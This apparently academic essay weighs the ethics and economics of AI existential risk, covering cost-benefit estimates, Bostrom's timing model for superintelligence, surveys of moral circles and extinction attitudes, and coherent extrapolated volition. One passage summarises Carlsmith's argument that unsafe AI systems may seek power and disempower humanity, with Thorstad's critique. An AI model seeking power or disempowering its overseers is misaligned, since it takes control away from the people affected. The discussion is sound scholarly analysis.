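The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match our evidence about our own, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They admit that this illustrates the claim's plausibility and that a full defence would take more space. On their most cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so their conclusion fails if the true reduction is half their estimate. On their preferred values for a life and for time, it breaks even at about 0.025 points.

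In the worked example, the same method values 3.4 million American lives at about $24 trillion before discounting, or $70,000 for every American. The method becomes unreliable at this scale because many families could not pay that much, and agencies derive their figures from what people pay to avoid much smaller risks. Shulman and Thornley's package costs only about $1,200 per American over the decade.

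Cost-benefit analysis also assumes values. It gives every American life the same value, but bases that value on what Americans are willing to pay, which depends on what they earn. An analyst who applied the method worldwide, using each country's own figures, would value a Malawian life at a small fraction of an American one. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation does not depend on saving foreigners, but they regard it as an additional reason for the spending. They note that the Biden administration included harm to other countries when it calculated the cost of carbon emissions.

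They argue that a policy based on this method would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. Longtermists could still persuade citizens to pay for extras, such as refuges that would help civilisation recover. If this argument is right, an American nationalist and a longtermist can both vote for the policy, and the enormous numbers in the table affect only what the government does after that.

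### Superintelligence for people already alive

A calculation limited to existing people does not always favour caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, asking when it would be best for people now living that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) arrive. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

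His simplest model compares building it now with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years instead, the limit falls to 33 per cent. These are the points at which average life expectancy is equal, and many people would refuse the gamble well before reaching them. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it on the spot.

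The later models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the best delay is about eight months. If people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, it becomes 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 80 per cent and safety work that removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the same discounting lengthens the best delay from 14 years to 76. Within each scenario, only the value placed on distant years of life has changed.

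Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whose lives are counted. Suppose that waiting one year to build superintelligence would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The wait would save 82 million existing people in expectation, but about 62 million people would die during that year, and a successful superintelligence might have saved most of them. If only existing people count, the benefit and the loss are close, and waiting two years for the same reduction in risk would do more harm than good. Bostrom counted all possible future people in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" and calculated that a one-point reduction would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

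Bostrom's model favors less delay than this arithmetic does because it gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The real number is lower because half the world's people are under about 31 and most of their risk lies decades ahead. With realistic death rates, short delays would do less harm than his tables imply.

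Giving priority to the worst off favours developing advanced AI sooner. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose if it goes badly, and less time to wait for it to become safer, than people with long and comfortable lives. Critics on the left who want AI policy to put today's poor before hypothetical descendants might not welcome this result, though they can question whether poor people would receive any cures that AI produced.

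Bostrom says that his discussion does not by itself imply particular policies, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's wording gives this reading some support. In one version, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the version posted for discussion he writes only that this becomes "plausible".

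A critic in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer. The critic argued that besides years of healthy life, existing people want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it might be one caucus in a moral parliament. He added that his earlier papers took an impersonal view that was even further from how governments make decisions.

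Another reader pointed out that many people, religious and secular, regard the pursuit of immortality as hubris and might dislike a transformed society almost as much as the end of humanity. This illustrates the framing claim, because including that value would change the result. For someone who thinks life after superintelligence would be half as good as life now, the 1,400 years count as 700. For someone who thinks it would have no value, no level of risk is low enough. Bostrom also sets aside "arcane" considerations, which include theology and digital minds with moral status. Excluding theology matters too, because someone who expects eternal life after death has less reason to gamble for 1,400 years on earth.

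Another commenter said the model leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including these futures would lower the acceptable risk for almost everyone, however wide their moral circle.

### Survival times flourishing

The calculations so far treat survival as the thing to protect. MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives this century, S, from the value of the future if it does, F. He measures F as a percentage of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is S × F.

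To illustrate, he sets S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. If S were 95 per cent and F 5 per cent, the second gain would be 361 times the first. With the first set of numbers, the one-point cut in extinction risk adds a tenth of a point to the value of the future, while raising F by one point adds eight times as much.

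These ratios compare the size of two problems, and MacAskill doesn't claim that work on flourishing is 36 times more useful. He thinks flourishing is more neglected but probably harder to make progress on. He also argues that preventing extinction is worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is likely to be badly coordinated and therefore to have a worse future.

S is mostly a forecast, but F depends on what makes a future good. MacAskill's F is low because he thinks even a world free of today's obvious problems might fall far short of what is possible. Ruth, the mother who puts her children and congregation first, might think that a future in which families raise children and people worship freely would be 90 per cent as good as the best humans could hope for. If she also thought such a future was likely, her F would be close to 90 per cent. With the same S of 80 per cent,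 perfecting the future would add about 8 points and ensuring survival about 18, so she would put survival first. She and MacAskill could agree on the dangers and on what is likely to happen, and still disagree about what to fund next.

### What a forecast can leave out

A nationalist and a cosmopolitan with the same evidence should predict the same date for when an AI system will first be able to run a company or design a vaccine, because that date does not depend on their ethics. Their values can properly affect which questions they ask. Shulman and Thornley cite a forecasting platform's question about whether the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within five years. A forecaster concerned mainly with the survival of her language or religion needs to ask a different question.

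Definitions of catastrophe can also introduce value judgements. Applying Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths requires only a count of the dead. In a survey they cite, machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent to human extinction or humanity's "permanent and severe disempowerment". Applying that definition also means judging what counts as severe. MacAskill defines an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value, so estimating its probability requires deciding what is valuable.

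Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. AI systems built on Earth could count as such life, so if they replaced humanity and flourished, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe under this definition. The definition might, however, apply if humanity survived in comfort but permanently refused advanced technology.

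Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Carlsmith's version of the argument about AI takeover. Its first five premises are predictions: powerful AI will become feasible, people will have strong incentives to build it, safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, some unsafe ones will seek power, and this will end with humanity fully disempowered. The forecast ends there, and the sixth premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

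Thorstad notes that someone could accept the first five and deny the sixth. They might think that adding people who would otherwise not exist doesn't make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, or that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Thorstad himself objects to the predictions. He argues that even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that AIs would seek it to the point of disempowering humanity, just as most people want money but don't rob banks. If he is right, forecasters should lower their estimates whatever their values.

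Two imaginary forecasters, Mei and Tomas, agree completely about what might happen by 2100. Mei thinks humans losing control of their future would be a catastrophe. Tomas cares how much flourishing there is, but does not mind whether humans or AIs enjoy it, or which of them are in charge.

| Outcome by 2100 | Probability for both | Catastrophe for Mei? | Catastrophe for Tomas? |
|---|---|---|---|
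| Humans remain in control | 80% | No | No |
| Conscious, flourishing AIs rule, and humans live on in comfort without power | 10% | Yes | No |
| Conscious, flourishing AIs replace humans, who die out peacefully | 5% | Yes | No |
| AIs that feel nothing kill everyone | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Reported probability of doom | | 20% | 5% |

Mei and Tomas both put the chance that no humans will be alive in 2100 at 10 per cent, so a newspaper that printed their two totals would mislead readers into thinking Mei was more pessimistic about technology. They differ less over substrate neutrality than it may seem, since Mei can accept that the AIs' lives matter and still think that losing power over their own lives is a catastrophe for humans.

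The totals can also differ because of how forecasters judge futures that humans control. Suppose that in 10 of the 80 points, humanity permanently gives up advanced AI and lives much as people do now. If Tomas thinks this loses nearly all the value the future could have had, he will add those points and report 15 per cent, while Mei stays at 20. Some religious communities, and many people who are content with ordinary human life, would call the same future a success. A forecaster can avoid hiding this disagreement by publishing the probability of each outcome before adding up the ones she calls doom.

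## Surveys and experiments on how widely the values are shared

The representation claim is about real people. Mei and Tomas are made up, so they can't show how many real forecasters, researchers or voters think as they do. One team has asked people who take part in the debate and people who don't the same question about human extinction. On most other points, the two groups have answered different questions in different surveys, so it is easy to mistake a difference in wording for a difference in values.

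### Who answers the Effective Altruism Survey

Effective altruists have funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk, so their movement's regular survey is a natural place to start. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists to compare them with, and people on the edge of the movement were probably less likely to answer.

About 69 per cent of the respondents were men, 75 per cent were white, and the median age was 31. Nearly 30 per cent of those who named a university had attended one of the 25 highest-ranked in the world. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and 4.5 per cent on the right or centre-right. In Gallup's polls of American adults that year, 25 per cent called themselves liberal and 37 per cent conservative. The comparison is rough because the movement is international, but that alone cannot explain so large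 a difference. The organisers left out the topic of religion in 2024 to save space. In earlier rounds, a large majority called themselves atheist, agnostic or non-religious, while most of the world's people belong to a religion.

People on the right may also be less likely to stay. In the 2024 data, the organisers could trace 12 of the 79 respondents (15 per cent) who had placed themselves on the right or centre-right in 2022, compared with 25 per cent of those on the left or centre-left. But 79 is a small sample, and some of the missing people may have skipped the survey or used another email address.

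The organisers have also asked about moral views. Jamie E and Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* the answers from the 2022 round, which had about 3,000 respondents. Forty-six per cent agreed that our effect on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, a view close to strong longtermism, and 37 per cent disagreed. Twenty-seven per cent agreed that most of the future's expected value comes from the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds, and 43 per cent disagreed. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that average agreement with such ideas had changed little by 2024.

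Strong longtermism therefore lacks majority support even here. The answers on digital minds are harder to interpret because the statement combines a moral view with a forecast. Respondents who think a machine with feelings would matter morally as much as a person, but doubt that anyone will ever build one, should disagree with the statement.

People who are more committed to the movement give higher priority to longtermist causes. In 2024, highly engaged respondents wanted to give 39 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30 per cent to causes that help people in the near term, while less engaged respondents wanted to give them 30 and 46 per cent respectively. The organisers labelled the first category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so a man who fears that AI will kill his children in 2035 would probably have chosen the same category as someone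 thinking about the year one million. We could learn about his fears of AI from his answer, but very little about how wide his moral circle is.

In the 2022 data, men, younger people and, to a slight degree, white respondents leaned further towards longtermist causes, but engagement mattered more than gender, age or race. Recruiting more women or older people might therefore change the movement's average priorities only a little, provided the recruits resemble the women and older people who already join.

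The survey covers the effective altruism movement, which only partly overlaps with the field of AI safety. Many respondents care mainly about malaria or farm animals, and many people who work on AI safety or policy have no connection with effective altruism and could hold quite different moral views. The averages above may therefore not apply to the staff of an AI company or a government safety institute.

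### Sharing out a hundred moral units

The movement's left-wing lean could matter because political outlook is correlated with how widely people spread their concern. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) asked 131 Americans to each divide 100 "moral units" among 16 rings. The rings widened from immediate family through friends, acquaintances, compatriots and people on all continents to mammals, amoebae, alien life, plants, rocks and all things in existence. Participants did the task twice, once for how they behave in daily life and once for how a person ideally should.

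More liberal participants divided their units more evenly between humans and everything else. The correlation between conservatism and the number of units given to humans was 0.32, so ideology accounted for about a tenth of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.26 when participants were asked how they should ideally behave. Apparently, neither conservatives nor liberals saw their own way of dividing the units as a fault.

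With a fixed budget, people can give units to whales only by giving fewer to others. Waytz and colleagues therefore repeated the task with 263 people who could hand out as many units as they liked. The totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, and the largest was ten times the number of digital lives in Bostrom's estimate. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans, but the correlation fell to 0.14, so ideology accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. Liberals and conservatives did not differ detectably in the total they gave, but this is weak evidence because a few enormous numbers can outweigh all the other answers.

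The meaning of a unit is also unclear. Waytz and colleagues told participants that the rings did not overlap, so units given to people on all continents would not reach the participants' own relatives. An impartial man who wanted each living person to get the same amount would have to put almost all of his 100 units in the outermost human ring, and he would appear to have abandoned his children. The researchers measured the size of a person's circle by multiplying each ring's number by the units in it and adding up the results. By that measure, someone who splits his units evenly between his immediate family (ring 1) and natural things including rocks (ring 15) scores 800, the same as someone who gives everything to the people of his continent (ring 8).

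The best-known result comes from a separate task, in which the same 131 people saw the 16 rings as a diagram and clicked on the one that best represented the extent of their moral circle. Waytz and colleagues turned the clicks into one heat map for liberals and one for conservatives, and the bright areas are further out on the liberals' map. A click marks the edge of a circle, so someone who clicks on "all living things" is including her mother along with the trees. People who share the maps online often misread the bright areas as showing where a group's concern goes, and conclude that liberals love trees and rocks more than their own families, or that conservatives care about nobody outside the home.

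The researchers made this mistake easier to make by captioning the maps as showing the "highest moral allocation", which describes the other task. They also used different colour scales, with a maximum of 20 for liberals and 12 for conservatives, so the same colour stands for a different number on each map.

In the larger studies by Waytz and colleagues, liberals and conservatives differed little in their love of family. Among more than 3,000 visitors to a website about moral psychology, the correlation between conservatism and love of family was 0.065, which Waytz and colleagues call exceedingly small. Politics was more strongly related to how people identified with larger groups. In another sample of about 14,000 visitors, conservatism correlated at 0.28 with identifying with one's country and at −0.34 with identifying with all humanity.

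Liberals heavily outnumbered conservatives among these volunteers, but the researchers found the same general pattern in nationally representative American data from the World Values Survey. Results were similar in Canada, Australia and Western Europe but varied more in Eastern Europe, so left-wing voters there may not have the moral circle that the American results suggest.

These correlations are too weak to show what any particular effective altruist thinks. The movement's eating habits are better evidence, because they require people to give something up every day. In 2024, 25.5 per cent of survey respondents called themselves vegan and 20.3 per cent vegetarian. In a 2023 Gallup poll of American adults, 1 per cent called themselves vegan and 4 per cent vegetarian. Some people avoid meat for their health or for the climate, but a difference that large suggests that effective altruists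 give animals much more weight than most Americans do.

### What people would grant a feeling machine

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asks nationally representative samples of American adults about AI in its AIMS survey (AI, Morality, and Sentience). In the 2023 round, one in five respondents thought that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on developing it.

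Those last two answers are compatible. Someone who thinks a feeling machine would deserve rights may want to stop companies from making one, just as they might oppose breeding dogs for a life in cages. Others may support a ban because they are afraid of AI. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier AIMS figures on perceived harm. In 2021, 51 per cent thought that AI might harm them personally, 69 per cent that it might harm people in the United States, and 65 per cent that it might harm future generations. In 2023, 48 per cent agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction.

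Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults to find out what changes people's moral concern. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In the first experiment, some read that Corion could switch itself on and choose its own goals, while others read that it could do neither. In the second, some read that Corion had moods and took intense pleasure in a cool breeze, while others read that it felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home.

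Participants largely accepted the description they read, rating Corion's capacity to feel at an average of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100 when it was described as having feelings and 6 when it was not. Their answers to the moral questions changed much less. On a scale from 1 to 7, describing Corion as having feelings raised agreement with statements such as "considerations of fairness apply to robots/AIs too" by about 0.4 points. It raised agreement that people should treat AIs with respect and not damage them without consent by about a third of a point, which could have been chance. In the first experiment, describing Corion as choosing its own goals raised both measures by about half a point or slightly more.

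The third and fourth experiments described Corion as having feelings, independence, both or neither. Feelings and independence each tended to raise moral concern, feelings slightly more. Either one alone produced most of the increase, and adding the second made little or no difference. So people do not treat feelings as the only thing that matters morally, although most philosophers who argue about digital minds give them a central place.

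A large change in what Americans believed about a machine's feelings barely changed what they thought machines deserved, but this does not show that they reject substrate neutrality. The moral questions were about robots and AIs in general. A participant might have thought that Corion deserved an apology from its boss and that her satnav deserved nothing, and her answers would not have shown the first opinion. Pauketat and colleagues also did not describe a human or an animal in Corion's position, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of what a mind is made of from the effect of what it can do.

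Reading that Corion had feelings had no consistent effect on opinions about policy. It raised support for bans on advanced AI in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. The release of ChatGPT between the second and third experiments may have changed what participants had in mind. Few people have a settled opinion about an imaginary assistant with feelings, so small changes in wording or in the news can alter their answers.

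### Is extinction uniquely bad?

To study how people judge human extinction, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a question that Parfit invented. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

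The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so someone who thinks mainly about the victims will say the first is worse. Someone who thinks mainly about the future will choose the second, because it leaves no survivors to rebuild. The researchers say that people who choose the second find extinction "uniquely bad".

They also tested four variations of the question on 1,251 British and 855 American adults. In one, they replaced people with zebras, and in another, they replaced death with sterility. In the third, they reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fourth, they said survivors would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The researchers also put the original question and the fourth variation to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named existential risk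 as their most important cause.

| What participants read | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| A reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| A promise of a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

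*Share of those who gave the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

On the original question, the gap between people who work on existential risk and the general public is 62 percentage points in Britain and 67 in the United States. When everyone imagines the same wonderful future, it shrinks to 18 and 28 points. Much of the original gap may therefore come from differences in the futures people picture. The public may expect the future to resemble the present, while people who work on existential risk imagine something much better. In a separate American sample, participants on average expected that if humanity survived, its future would be only slightly better than today, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse.

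Besides its forecast, the wonderful-future version told participants that extinction would mean the loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", which the original question did not mention. A participant who valued that knowledge and culture could choose the second difference for that reason, without thinking that unborn people have any claim to exist. When Schubert and colleagues asked the separate American sample whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

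The 86 per cent figure also represents only 24 of 28 people. A sample that small is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 69 to 94 per cent, which still leaves a large gap. The selection of participants is a more serious problem. The researchers recruited through the movement's newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, then kept only people who considered reducing that risk the most important cause. Such people are very likely to find extinction especially bad, so the result does not show what the average effective altruist or AI safety researcher thinks.

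Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to that view. That is possible, but the test uses short puzzles, and people who are good at puzzles may also be more educated or more familiar with this kind of thought experiment. The correlation does not show that the people who chose the first difference made a mistake.

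### Priorities in the United States and China

In a later paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese participants whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. Sixty-nine per cent of the Americans and 70 per cent of the Chinese participants said it would be bad, while 7 and 9 per cent respectively said it would be good. The rest said neither.

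Americans and Chinese also gave broadly similar estimates of the risk. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent, but the researchers could not distinguish this difference from chance in samples of this size. They also cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, whose median estimate was 6 per cent. If these figures are right, ordinary Americans and experts can disagree about priorities even when they give similar estimates of the risk.

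The priority people give to reducing the risk of extinction depends heavily on whether they have to compare it with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans, without naming any other issues, whether reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, 63 per cent agreed. When they asked another American sample to rank it among eight issues, its average position was sixth, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

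The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. An official who multiplied probabilities by lives, as in the earlier worked example, would set a far lower threshold even if she counted only people alive now.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the threshold, which is how likely people think human extinction must be before preventing it should come first. They began by asking half the participants the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. These participants then gave a median threshold of 9.5 per cent for human extinction, compared with 20 per cent among the others. But the two groups had almost the same preferences when they compared extinction with health care, education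 and other issues. In a further study, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change people's priorities either.

In all surveys of this kind, people will state a threshold if a researcher asks for one, but the threshold may have little to do with how they choose. For example, someone who agrees that preventing extinction must come first may still vote for the candidate who promises to shorten hospital waiting lists.

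Including China makes the comparison less Western, but 143 people from an online panel cannot represent 1.4 billion, and their answers are not evidence about people in Nigeria, Indonesia or Brazil. These studies also did not ask how participants would feel about human extinction if conscious AIs lived on, a question that matters a great deal in the debate about AI. The scenarios Schubert and colleagues described were futures with people and a future with none.

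### The gap on each commitment

The large gap that Schubert and colleagues measured concerns the value of humanity's future, which is separate from all three commitments. A cosmopolitan with a person-affecting view would agree with most of the British public that the first difference is greater.

None of these studies reports what share of either group holds the egalitarian commitment that each person's claims count equally. Schubert and colleagues did give both groups a scale that measures a similar commitment, to the greatest overall welfare regardless of who receives it. But a Catholic who believes that everyone has equal dignity and rejects adding up welfare could score low on that scale, so comparing scores would not show how many people hold the egalitarian commitment.

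There is more evidence about the cosmopolitan commitment. David Althaus, Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported in 2022 that effective altruists scored higher than a sample of American adults on "expansive altruism", a willingness to make sacrifices for others, including people far away. It is therefore fairly clear that effective altruists are more cosmopolitan, which fits with how the movement spends its money. How much more is harder to state, because the scale measures generosity as well as belief. Someone who thinks a child in Malawi matters as much as a neighbour's child, but is unwilling to make sacrifices for either, would get a low score.

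Comparing the causes that each group supports would not show whether their values differ. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* reports how about 5,600 American adults viewed ten causes in early 2025, including global health, farmed animals and existential risk. Effective altruists rate many similar causes in their own survey. But some people may rank foreign aid low because they care less about foreigners, and others because they think officials steal the money. Only the first reason is a difference in values.

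Thirty-eight per cent of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 27 per cent of effective altruists agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other non-biological minds. These figures can't show which group cares more about AI, because the first question was about what a sentient machine should have and the second was about where most of the future's value will be. Neither question isolates substrate neutrality, the view that a mind's moral worth doesn't depend on what it is made of, so the size of any gap between the groups on this point is unknown. A better test would describe two beings in the same pain, one made of flesh and the other of silicon, and ask both groups how much they would spend to relieve each.

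## Proposals for dividing the future among people who disagree

People who disagree about whose interests count can look for a procedure that all of them would accept. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would have a superintelligent AI work out what people would want after more thought, and act on the wishes they share. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would instead give everyone a claim to part of the universe and let them keep or sell it. Before either procedure starts, someone has to decide who takes part and which actions to forbid, and people with different values will make those decisions differently.

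### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Yudkowsky published the idea in 2004. He wanted to give a superintelligent AI a goal other than its programmers' moral opinions, and he began with the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B gives him box B.

The AI would do something similar for everyone. It would model each person's beliefs and wishes, then predict how those wishes would change if the person knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up further together with other people. It would then compare the results, letting shared wishes reinforce one another while conflicting ones tended to cancel out, and act only on the wishes that people strongly share. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement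 to rule something out than to do it. He also thought that people's extrapolated wishes might include a better procedure, which would then replace this one.

Suppose an AI of this kind serves a valley with 100 inhabitants. Sixty want a dam, and forty oppose it because it would flood their ancestors' graves. Fifty of the sixty want the dam only because they mistakenly think the wells are running dry. Once the AI corrects for that mistake, ten people want the dam and forty oppose it, so the AI doesn't build it. All hundred want a cure for a local fever, so the AI looks for one.

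The case gets harder if the AI also corrects the objectors' beliefs. Some of them believe that the dead will suffer if water covers their graves. An AI convinced that the dead feel nothing will predict that these people would drop their objection if they knew more. Others want to honour the graves whatever the dead feel, so they would still object. The AI's view of religion therefore affects the result, even though nobody told it to favour or oppose any religion.

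Yudkowsky's conditions can also conflict. Ruth, the devout mother of three, wishes her faith were stronger, so making her more like the person she wishes she were would strengthen it, but learning more and thinking faster might weaken it. What she "would want" then depends on how much weight the AI gives each condition. Yudkowsky's answer was to extrapolate people as they themselves would wish. But the AI needs a method for finding out what they would wish, and its designers have to choose that first method for everyone.

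The proposal does treat people alike in giving the programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's. Ruth therefore has less reason to fear an AI built by atheists than she would if it simply obeyed its owner, and atheists have less reason to race her church to build one.

A common objection is that a self who had thought for a thousand years might be a stranger. To get around this, one commenter in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan suggested that the AI ask what a person's future selves would do if they were trying to help her as she is now, and act only where many simulated versions of them agreed. This might protect Ruth's church from a later self who had lost interest in it. But the later self might try to lead Ruth away from her faith, certain that she would be happier without it, much as Soares hoped to lead fish towards an understanding of friendship.

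Yudkowsky later wrote that nobody should attempt coherent extrapolated volition with the first advanced AI they build, because it is too complicated.

### Whose wishes enter

Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would extrapolate the wishes of all living humans. People can accept "everyone alive" as the boundary without haggling over exceptions. He argued that the AI would protect animals if humans would care about them after more thought, even though it would not extrapolate the animals' own wishes.

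The philosopher Adrià Moret thinks this leaves too much to chance. In a 2023 paper he proposed "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition", in which the AI would directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. He argues that a superintelligent AI's decisions would affect these beings in ways that matter morally, and that humans might never care enough about them, however long they reflected. The AI could then permit suffering on an astronomical scale. Moret concludes that there are very strong reasons to prefer his version, although other considerations could outweigh them.

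He is right that a group's interests are poorly protected when they depend on someone else's conscience. Few women would have been satisfied with a parliament of men who promised to reflect carefully on what women needed. But women could tell the parliament what they wanted, which a hen can't do. An AI could reasonably infer that a hen wants to avoid pain and have room to move. It makes much less sense to ask what she would want if she knew more, because a hen who understood farming and death would have a completely different mind.

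Population size matters too, since more than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, compared with 8.2 billion people. If each being counted equally, chickens would outweigh humans wherever their wishes conflicted. If each chicken instead had the weight of 0.001 that the father in the earlier example gave a hen, the world's chickens would together count as much as 20 million people, about the population of Chile. Someone would have to choose the weight before the AI could begin, and Moret and Ruth would choose very different ones.

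If the AI consults only beings that exist when it starts, there may be no digital minds to consult, and it would then settle the future of what could be the largest population without their input. If it keeps adding new minds as they are created, it faces the problem Bostrom and Shulman describe, that voters could be mass-produced.

Both versions leave out the dead. Someone who shares Burke's view of society as a partnership across generations might want the AI to consult the wishes of the dead, many of whom expressed them more clearly than animals can. Yudkowsky could reply, as he does about animals, that the AI will respect the dead if the living would want it to. Moret's objection that this leaves the treatment of animals to chance would then apply to the dead as well.

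### Galaxies for everyone

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues released the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. They call their proposal Plan A and describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover what happens to the rest of the universe, and the AI Futures Project lists the supplement under "Speculative Analysis".

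In the epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space. One commenter put the expected share at a ten-billionth of everything within reach. Estimates of how many galaxies spacecraft could ever reach range from about 4 billion to 20 billion, so an equal share for everyone now alive would be roughly half a galaxy to two and a half galaxies. Half of a galaxy like ours contains at least 50 billion stars.

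Owners could keep their claims or sell them. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an essay by a reader who would welcome most of the plan, Kokotajlo's team considered making people wait before they could sell. The team also considered dividing the universe in stages, with 10 per cent of resources allocated immediately, 10 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after a millennium. Another scheme would give 10 per cent to people who had behaved altruistically. Everyone would have certain universal rights, and nobody could practise slavery or torture.

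Giving everyone an equal claim would put the cosmopolitan commitment into practice more fully than any government does now, since a farmer in Chad would get as large a share of space as a pensioner in San Francisco. Equal shares also go beyond the egalitarian commitment, which requires only that everyone count equally. Kokotajlo's team argues for a broad division on practical grounds. If people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the years before superintelligence competing for it instead of cooperating to reduce the danger.

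The share for altruists is harder to make neutral. If a million winners split the reserved tenth of 20 billion galaxies, each would get 2,000, about 900 times each person's equal share of the rest. Judges would have to compare Ruth, who has given years to her children and her congregation, with an engineer who gave up a high salary to work on AI safety. A panel of cosmopolitans might reward only the engineer. According to the essay, people would also learn to satisfy whatever measure of altruism the judges used, and probably no one facing permanent inequality would choose good deeds over getting rich.

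The bans also need interpretation. The supplement says that advanced AI might have to think hard to find the exact limits of the ban on torture, which depend on unsolved questions such as which experiences are unpleasant in themselves. It also raises the question of whether to allow an unpleasant experience if a very good life depends on it. Many religious people fast, and some go through painful rites, for a similar reason.

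Some cases might escape both bans. A commenter imagined owners who would keep their galaxies in order to be worshipped by new forms of life. If an owner designed those creatures to love worshipping her, they might never suffer or try to leave. A court could not easily call that slavery, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person's interests count equally.

Another commenter asked why the delegates negotiating the division would not first have their AIs solve moral philosophy. One of the plan's authors replied that people should mostly hand such problems to the AIs by then, but that the team wanted to show what a solution might look like. The author conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy could be very difficult. It would also be hard for Ruth to accept a machine's answer about God or the family, even if the machine had reasoned well.

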